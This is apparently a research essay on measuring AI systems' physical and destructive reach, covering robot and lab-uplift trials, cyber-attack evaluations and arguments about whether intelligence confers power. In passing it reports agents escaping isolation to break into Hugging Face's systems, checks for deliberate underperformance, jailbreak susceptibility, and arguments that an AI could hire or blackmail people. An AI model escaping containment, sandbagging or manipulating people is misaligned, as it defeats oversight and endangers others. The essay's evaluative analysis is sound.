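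Google's Gemini ER 1.5, which has extra training for reasoning about the physical world, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, compared with 12 of 30 for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence that such training doesn't help, because the difference is small and Gemini ER may be based on a smaller model.

Sharrock and colleagues also point out that robots that fold clothes or unload dishwashers use fairly small language models as planners. They think the limit on these robots is the second model, which controls movement. If so, a more intelligent planner would add little to what the robots can do now, but could add a lot once movement control improves.

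Robots' movement is improving. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its robot model π*0.6 could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso with a professional machine. However, using a familiar espresso machine is easier than finding the coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Laboratory robots seem to be at an earlier stage. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model that can carry out several fixed laboratory procedures in simulation. The tests on real equipment covered only four benchtop tasks with one type of robot arm. The paper reports a substantial gap between these results and a system that scientists could trust with a real experiment, since real laboratories have contamination, varying materials and unexpected failures.

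### Programming a robot dog

A language model can also affect the physical world by writing the program that controls a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. One team had Claude, and the other had only the internet. Both teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then had to write their own, and finally had to make the dog find and fetch the ball by itself.

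The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the dog and its sensors. The other team believed some wrong information they found online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers.

Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude told its dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the dog before it hit the table.

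This was one day's work by two teams whose members used Claude every day, so the exact speed-up means little. The repeat is more striking. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, had Claude Opus 4.7 do the work without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, gave the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

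| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Opus 4.1, which the team with Claude had used, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Anthropic hadn't made a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills in between, so they seem to have improved with its general ability.

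Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could position the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but it controlled the push poorly. People steering the dog by hand could do this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting the next push. The experiment illustrates Moravec's paradox. Claude connected to the sensors in minutes, a task that took people hours, but nudging a ball, which people found easy, was too hard for its program.

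The paradox doesn't imply a permanent limit. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models probably could too, with more time and better supporting software.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about users who follow a model's advice comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a research non-profit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

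The warm-up task was to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The next three, the core tasks, were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together they model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was to measure an amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA.

Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. They could try each task as often as they liked. Both groups had four hours of training in using language models. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

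Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measure liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Grow cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assemble DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Produce a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measure RNA | 10% | 7% |
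| **All three core tasks** | **5%** | **7%** |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session, where 80% of the AI group succeeded compared with 62.5% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Across the tasks, it had more members reach each intermediate step, with few exceptions.

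Language models may therefore have helped somewhat, but too few people finished for the trial to measure this well. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models of mid-2025 probably didn't transform what novices could do, but they could have helped enough to matter.

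Researchers call such a difference uplift, meaning how much better people do with an AI system than with the other resources they have. Studies of written work had found much more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. Earlier hands-on trials were too small to be conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight people that found no evidence of uplift and one with ten whose results tended to favour the AI group.

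### Why good answers didn't become manual skill

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain from practice and find hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing many times. Even moving liquid between containers depends on the angle of the tool, the thickness of the liquid and the speed of the hand, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right.

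The trial partly supports this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like. Generated videos aren't a good substitute yet. *LabInstruct* (2026) tested eight video models on laboratory procedures and found that they often made scenes look right but left out steps or put them in the wrong order.

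Yet more than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was also to blame. They studied the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and then assemble them. According to the trial's records, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces but only 12 went on to succeed, which made it look as if most had failed at the manual work.

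But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues worked out from the participants' notebooks that only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the manual work could therefore have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41%, rather than 12 in 56, or 21%.

Choosing the pieces was computer work, so the models should have been able to help. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Novices had little to check the answers against, though a trained biologist might have noticed the errors.

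Participants may also not have used the models as well as they could have, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices who used them. But practice may not have been enough, because participants in Active Site's trial who used the models more weren't clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

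Newer models should give fewer wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may also have been more careful with the lab work.

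The new results cover only the models' advice, so measuring what novices could do with it would take another laboratory trial. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to one of its authors, writing for METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The author proposes running a trial about every six months, alongside the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

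### How much depends on access

Written tests didn't predict the results of Active Site's trial well, so a model's general score isn't a reliable measure of its physical reach. The same seems to be true when a model operates the equipment itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents ran an advanced microscope. Their scores on questions about the subject didn't reliably predict how well they did the work.

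Even AI systems with strong scientific ability still usually need people to do the physical work. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026), a team of AI agents took a few days to design 92 small proteins that might attach to new variants of the COVID-19 virus. Scientists at a research institute then made and tested them, and several looked promising. The agents didn't know what equipment the scientists had, so people had to decide which suggestions were worth trying.

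A robotic laboratory can remove much of this dependence. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments for the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. In six months, the cost of making a test protein fell to $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record. People chose the problem, set the limits and improved some of the materials, but robots handled the liquids, so GPT-5 didn't need that skill.

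In March 2026, Ginkgo began letting scientists submit a procedure in plain language and get an immediate price for having its robots run it. Few companies seem to be benefiting from AI in this way yet. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a survey of 300 industry leaders in which 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and 1% in the laboratory.

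The evidence suggests that physical reach grows with general intelligence but lags behind it, and that the lag is greater for delicate movement than for operating ready-made equipment. At any given time, though, access probably matters more than a modest gain in intelligence. Opus 4.7 could do nothing to the robot dog until somebody plugged in a laptop, and ten minutes later it was controlling the dog with a program it had written. Giving a model an account at an automated laboratory could also extend its physical reach immediately, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal the change.

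## Destructive reach: how much harm a system could do

Destructive reach depends on circumstances such as where a system works. Two robots may be equally good at turning valves, but the one in a chemical plant could do far more harm than the one in a greenhouse. Because destructive reach is the largest possible harm rather than the average, a system that does no harm in 9,999 of 10,000 uses can still have a very large destructive reach.

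Destructive reach covers only how severe the harm could be, so an assessor also needs to know how likely it is. Yu and colleagues want AI safety tests to follow safety engineering, which treats risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. By that rule, a one-in-10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is as bad as ten certain deaths.

### Destruction without intelligence

A nuclear warhead can destroy a city but has no intelligence. Its power comes from the intelligence of the physicists who designed it, but it now works without them, and an assessor has to judge what it can do now.

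NotPetya was a computer worm that the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military. In June 2017 it got into companies through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread by itself, following fixed rules without learning. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier, and it also collected passwords from infected machines, which let it into some updated ones. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and a White House estimate put the total damage at $10 billion.

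Specialised design models are a less clear case, because they have a narrow kind of ability. CSIS describes a 2026 study that used models trained on genomes to propose thousands of new bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. Researchers made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. Such a model can design something that functions in a living cell, even though it can't hold a conversation. The study also needed expert researchers, extra training and a lot of laboratory work, so the model's destructive reach depends almost entirely on who is using it. Similarly, a model that helps chemists avoid toxic drugs contains knowledge that someone else could misuse.

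### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, propose a category of dangerous AI based on a system's effects instead of its intelligence. They call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would cause an unstoppable transformation of the Earth at least as significant as everything humanity has done to it so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. "Unstoppable" means that no group of people alive at the time could halt or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed that they should. Altering the kind of transformation doesn't count as stopping it.

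Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence, since a system needn't be smarter than people in practically every field to threaten human survival. They suggest three abilities that might each be enough:

- doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined
- copying itself and using up resources too quickly for people to intervene
- manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources.

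A system's ability to copy itself seems much less like general intelligence than an ability to outdo all the world's experts. Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can kill a much more intelligent animal as a side effect of copying itself. It only has to solve the specific problem of overcoming the animal's immune system.

NotPetya fails both conditions, because its damage was tiny compared with the industrial revolution and companies rebuilt their systems. A hypothetical machine that only builds copies of itself from common materials shows what a narrow system would need to meet them. If the number of machines doubled every month, starting from one, there would be about a billion after 30 months, and people would have more than two years to find a way to destroy them. If the number doubled every day, people would have one month. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and people might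 find a weakness that a fixed design couldn't correct. But a biological virus can get around defences by mutating, without any intelligence, so a narrow system could meet the definition in principle.

A narrow system could also qualify by controlling something that is already destructive. Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, however simple. For example, a government could let a computer follow a single rule, which is to launch thousands of nuclear missiles whenever a sensor detects an explosion. Nobody could undo the result once the missiles were in the air, and a large enough nuclear war might well change the Earth as much as the industrial revolution did.

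Prepotence is less useful as a measure, because a system either has it or doesn't, and nobody could safely test for it. It also isn't the same thing as harm. A prepotent system could in theory preserve the conditions people need to live, although Critch and Krueger expect that an arbitrary one would destroy those conditions, because people need particular temperatures, air, water and food, while machines can work on Mars. Assessors also need to be able to measure dangers that fall far short of prepotence, such as an engineered pandemic that killed ten million people.

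### How far each user is from a particular harm

CSIS uses a ladder to represent what a person already has and what AI adds. The ladder leads to a "gate", the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be.

Suppose some biological attack takes ten rungs of knowledge, skill, equipment, materials and money. The numbers in this table are invented.

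| Actor | Rungs before AI | Rungs AI adds | Rungs still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Expert with a laboratory | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| State programme | 8 | 2 | 0 |

AI helps the novice most and the state least, but with that help the state can now carry out the attack, while the novice still can't. A test that measured only how much a model helps would therefore wrongly rank the novice above the state in the risk of a successful attack.

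Real evidence fits parts of this picture. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. But the study tested written plans, and the hands-on trial with novices found no significant effect on whether they completed the work. The bacteriophage study is more relevant to experts, because its researchers already had a laboratory and training.

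Nuclear weapons show most clearly how a model's effect depends on who uses it. A model can explain to a novice how uranium enrichment works, but it can't supply the uranium or the facilities, which a nuclear physicist working alone would also lack. In a 2025 paper cited by CSIS, David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue that AI could reduce the need for specialised know-how in a state that already has scientists, industry and civilian reactors, and might make a secret programme there harder to detect.

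The ladder is a good way to stop people from calling a model dangerous without saying in whose hands. It can mislead, though, because one resource can't always replace another. Someone with no nuclear material can't make up for it with better physics. The ladder also leaves out how many people might attempt an attack. If a million people tried, and a model gave each of them a one-in-100,000 chance of success, about ten would succeed.

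Defenders can make harm harder to cause without changing the model. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they ask for. In software, Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigeration, including one that lets an attacker take it over without a password. The first attempted attack came an hour and 40 minutes later, and the manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes months before. A shop that left the controller open to the internet could lose its refrigeration, but putting it behind a private network made the shop much safer from the same attacker.

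An assessor also can't assume that a system will stay within the access it is given. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

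### How tests for dangerous capabilities work

Knowledge questions are the easiest test to run. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, meant as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for several models on the 408 chemistry questions, ranging from 58.6% to 78.2%. Guessing would give 25%. The best model, GLM-5.3, beat Kimi K3 by 1.2 percentage points, or only about five questions.

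According to the report, a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model could help anyone make a chemical weapon. If testers had ruled out refusals and deliberate mistakes, a very low score would be more informative, because a model that lacks the basic knowledge is unlikely to help much with the rest of the work. Knowledge questions are therefore best for deciding which models need more expensive tests.

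Some developers also test whether a model can plan experiments and work out why they failed. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes public and private tests of these skills and of knowledge. The model did no better than comparable models whose parameters were already public, which suggests that releasing it would add little danger. This comparison is sensible, but the baseline rises each time a more capable model is made public. If each is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look harmless while ten of them together add a lot of danger.

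A simulated attack tests whether a model can carry out an attack or only describe one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers short hacking exercises and a longer simulation called The Last Ones, in which a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

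These networks had no active defenders, and the model lost nothing by setting off an alert. This could matter enormously in an attack with many steps. If each of 32 steps had an independent 2% chance of alerting somebody, the attacker would remain unnoticed throughout with probability

$$0.98^{32} \approx 0.52.$$

If each step had a 10% chance of being noticed, the probability of finishing unnoticed would be about 0.03. A model that finishes 30% of its attempts on an undefended network might then finish only 1% unnoticed. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, and that the tests can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

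Failures in such simulations are just as hard to interpret. Mythos Preview couldn't complete another of AISI's simulations, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the office computers, so its failure was only weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment. AISI later reported that the version Anthropic gave its partners in April had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

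Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, so they come closest to measuring what the model adds. But they are slow, and researchers have to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous work. The results also apply only to people like the participants, so a trial with undergraduates can't show what a model would add for a professional virologist.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge whether its answers would work. They can follow up on a surprising answer and recognise a dangerous idea that isn't in any answer key. But experts may disagree with each other. They may also overestimate how much the model would help a novice, because they know which questions to ask and which answers to ignore.

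Developers combine methods because each one misses something. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes fixed question sets, outside testing and a check for deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The combined evidence is most convincing when the methods have different weaknesses; five sets of multiple-choice questions, for example, would all fail to test the practical work.

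### Claude Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence about destructive reach because an attack on software can take place entirely on computers. Developers can also check automatically whether an attack worked, which makes the skill easier to train.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't release it to the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that a group including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase got access instead, to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing.

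Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who wanted to know how much people had helped the model and under what conditions it had found the flaws. Marcus also considers the question of whether Mythos is a general intelligence a distraction, because an AI system can cause harm without being one.

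Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a security flaw from exploiting it. Finding a flaw is like noticing that a window doesn't lock, and exploiting it is like getting into the house. An attacker needs both skills, while a defender may need only to find the flaw and fix it. An exploit can still help the defender confirm that the flaw is real.

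Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index like its index of general capability. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Newer and harder benchmarks showed a clear gap between the two models. Some commentators had called them equal, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several benchmarks in the index were nearly saturated.

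Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use for the search, so the rise could have come from more searching rather than a more capable model. To measure the model's contribution, someone would have to give an older model the same budget and software.

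The limited evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The security company AISLE says that even some small public models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview also found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, after other AI tools had already examined it. Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which could still matter a lot in practice because people have to check each report.

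### A hundred thousand recorded flaws

The share of known security flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, according to Clubic. We might expect that share to have grown if AI had greatly increased what attackers could do. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. Only 442 of the flaws, less than half a percent, are credited to Anthropic.

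Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a similar share for flaws found with AI, 14 out of 1,061. So far, these flaws don't seem unusually likely to lead to attacks. This makes sense, because a recorded flaw is usually one that somebody reported so that the manufacturer could fix it. A flaw that an attacker finds and keeps secret won't appear in these figures until someone else discovers it.

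A stable share is only partly reassuring, because 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is more than twice as many as 1.4% of 48,000. VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2026, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports 884 newly exploited flaws for 2025. The company may have counted somewhat differently in the two years, but the increase is large.

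The percentage of recorded flaws that are exploited may not mean much. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate it because more organisations can now give flaws an official number. If they register many minor flaws that nobody would have recorded before, the percentage will fall even if attackers are just as active. Attacks could therefore increase while the percentage stays the same.

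Attackers are also getting faster. Clubic reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. A company that installed every fix 100 days after the flaw's publication would have been in time for more than half of the exploited flaws in 2025, but fewer than half in early 2026. These figures don't show how much of the change is due to AI.

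These counts don't measure destructive reach directly, because a harmless flaw counts as much as a disastrous one. NotPetya caused $10 billion of damage using stolen passwords and a flaw that already had a fix. The number of exploited flaws could fall while the worst possible attack became more damaging.

### Whether danger follows general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether scores on dangerous topics simply reflect how capable a model is overall. They combined ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, then compared it with the models' scores on WMDP. The rank correlations were 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper prints them as negative numbers because it counts dangerous knowledge as a lack of safety.)

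These are very high correlations. Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.68 with each other, though the comparison is a little unfair because a combined score has less random error than a single test. In 2024, then, someone could have predicted a model's dangerous knowledge quite well from its general score alone.

Resistance to misuse didn't improve in the same way. On three tests of jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, the correlation between general capability and resistance was between −0.28 and −0.43. The more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to trick, and they also had more knowledge that would be useful to an attacker.

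The 2024 results cover much weaker models than today's, and the scores for dangerous knowledge come only from multiple-choice questions. The newer *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' scores, so the general factor still exists. But its benchmarks measure economic performance, so they can't show whether skill at breaking into a network still rises with other skills.

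In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Mythos Preview's abilities were roughly what one would expect given its larger size and the time that had passed, but that it had crossed a dangerous threshold in cybersecurity, though probably not elsewhere. If he is right, steady general progress can produce a sudden change in danger. For example, if a break-in requires ten steps and a model's chance of success at each one rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 60%.

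Developers could also weaken the correlation on purpose, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or by training a model to forget it. If a capable model gets a low WMDP score, these methods may have worked, or the model may be refusing to answer or deliberately failing. Briefly retraining a copy could help show which explanation is right.

Specialised models are the clearest exception. The models that designed working bacteriophages can't process the written questions in WMDP, so a test of dangerous knowledge would miss what they can do, just as a general index can.

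## Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Some people expect a highly intelligent system to work out how to get money, robots and important passwords even if it starts with none of them. If they are right, an assessor should watch intelligence above everything else, because physical and destructive reach will follow from it.

### The argument

Yudkowsky has argued for about two decades that greater intelligence brings greater power. In his essay *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), he mocks the idea that intelligence is no match for a gun, since people needed intelligence to invent guns. He adds that people also use their brains to make money and to charm each other.

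In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI system might develop: strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity, and intelligence amplification (making AI systems more intelligent).

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets a lower threshold. It says a system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Its examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military and political strategy. A system that was superhuman only at persuasion might qualify, but a chess engine doesn't, because winning at chess brings very little power.

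The argument that these writers have in common goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence improves a system's performance at strategy, science, engineering and persuasion.
2. Good performance at these tasks brings resources and influence.
3. A system with a large enough lead could gain resources and influence faster than others could stop it.
4. So intelligence is the right quantity to watch.

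People who accept much of this still disagree widely about the danger. According to *The Problem*, published by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky cofounded, human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt development. In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 5% that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. A year later, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His estimate depends on AI systems' propensity to seek power as well as their capability.

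### Whether intelligence is one thing

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that intelligence alone, however great, can't solve every problem, because learning about the world requires investigating it one subject at a time.

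Carlsmith argues that one system can be more intelligent than another even though intelligence has many dimensions, just as a mansion can be a better house than a shack. That seems right when one system is better in nearly every way. It is harder to rank a mansion with a leaking roof against a dry cottage, and today's models are more like the leaking mansion because their abilities are uneven.

There is also good evidence that some abilities are general. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) points out that people, unlike mice, can build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. Humans didn't evolve separate parts of the brain for marine engineering and particle physics, so whatever makes them good at these things must have evolved for something else. Language models' scores on different tests also tend to rise together, though the studies that found this didn't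 test persuasion or political strategy.

The economist Robin Hanson suggests, in posts such as *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), that "intelligence" in these arguments means little more than being better at mental tasks in general. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016) similarly responds to a talk about AI overtaking humans by asking what AI would be better at. If Hanson is right, an intelligent system is good at strategy merely by definition, because strategy is one of the mental tasks that "intelligence" covers. We would learn nothing about its skill at strategy from its score in mathematics.

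The second premise can be made true by definition in the same way. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that, by that definition, the most intelligent people alive would be Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the claim that it brings power could be false, and the fact that physicists don't run the world is evidence against it.

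Carlsmith avoids this problem by using "intelligence" to mean a loose group of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and deducing, and by explicitly leaving out broader ideas such as "achieving objectives". MIRI thinks the debate changes little if people stop using the word. That may be true, but an assessor would then need separate evidence about each ability.

AI Prospects' *Why intelligence isn't a thing* suggests distinguishing a system's existing skills from its ability to learn, much as Chollet does. Both matter for power, because a highly skilled system that couldn't learn might be formidable at release but fail to adapt once its opponents changed their methods.

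The first premise is therefore true as a tendency. A model with more general ability will usually be better at science and engineering. It will probably also be better at persuasion and strategy, but there is much less evidence for this.

### How far ahead a clever system can see

One reason to expect less from strategy is chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow until prediction becomes useless. Jeffrey Heninger made this argument for the research group AI Impacts in 2023, and one of his examples was pinball. Suppose we know where the ball is to within an error $\varepsilon$, each bounce multiplies the error by $k$, and the prediction becomes useless once the error reaches $L$. The number of bounces we can predict is

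$$n = \frac{\log(L/\varepsilon)}{\log k}.$$

If $k$ is 10 and $L$ is 10 centimetres, then knowing the ball's position to within the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ metres, lets us predict nine bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely lets us predict only three more, however intelligent the predictor is.

A skilled pinball player doesn't need to predict many bounces, because they can catch the ball on a flipper, let it settle and aim again. Chaos is a good reason to doubt that a system could carry out an elaborate plan lasting for years. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the system could react well to each new situation, or design machines, which engineers deliberately make predictable.

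In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect little improvement in forecasting events such as elections, or in persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that trained people are already close to the limit at both. If so, a system far better than people at mathematics might be only slightly better at these two tasks. Their view seems more secure for elections, where some uncertainty would remain however good the forecaster was. The limit on persuasion is harder to determine.

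### Hawking's cat

Even a brilliant strategist may be unable to get what it wants. Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking was far more intelligent than the cat and may have known a lot about how cats behave, but he couldn't make it get in if it didn't want to.

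Cegłowski thinks an AI system on a server would be in much the same position, because it would have to talk people into things. He adds that strength would help less than you might think, because although Einstein could have grabbed his cat, the cat could have done pretty well in the physical struggle.

MIRI answers that Hawking could hire someone. An AI system with an internet connection could also hire people through a site such as TaskRabbit, trade shares, make phone calls and rent computers. MIRI adds that people are much easier to influence than cats, because they act on abstract ideas and long chains of reasoning, and you can pay or blackmail them.

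The example may even support the opposite conclusion. *AI will change the world but won't take it over* makes a similar point about persuading a dog to give up its bone. A reader of the LessWrong copy observed that nobody can talk a rock into anything either. A listener has to be fairly complex before persuasion is possible. Another reader thought people are clearly better than dogs at getting a dog to part with a bone, since a person can distract it or offer it something nicer.

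So the cat is a poor analogy for humanity. But hiring someone takes more than intelligence. Hawking would need money, a way to contact people, and somebody willing to do the job, and he had all of these partly because a university employed him and the public admired him. Even GPT-4 had help from human testers when it recruited its TaskRabbit worker. Cegłowski's example does show that intelligence needs some means of acting. MIRI replies that an internet connection is often enough, which is plausible for small jobs but less clear for jobs where the worker would want to know who was paying and why.

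Cegłowski's other animal example is the Australian army's campaign against emus in 1932. Soldiers with machine guns went after the birds, which scattered, and the army gave up. MIRI replies that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side, as when people went from fighting rats with clubs to using traps, poison and birth control. The same happened with the emus. Australia later paid local hunters a bounty for each bird, and they claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. The bounty worked far better than the machine guns because there was a government to run it and people who wanted the money.

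### Long plans and short tasks

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at hacking, software and parts of science, but they doubt that this will make AI systems the leaders of society. They argue that the longer-term a decision is, the more its results depend on chance and on what many other people do, so a cleverer decision-maker has less of an advantage. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated forecast is much better than a simple one for tomorrow but barely better for a day several months away.

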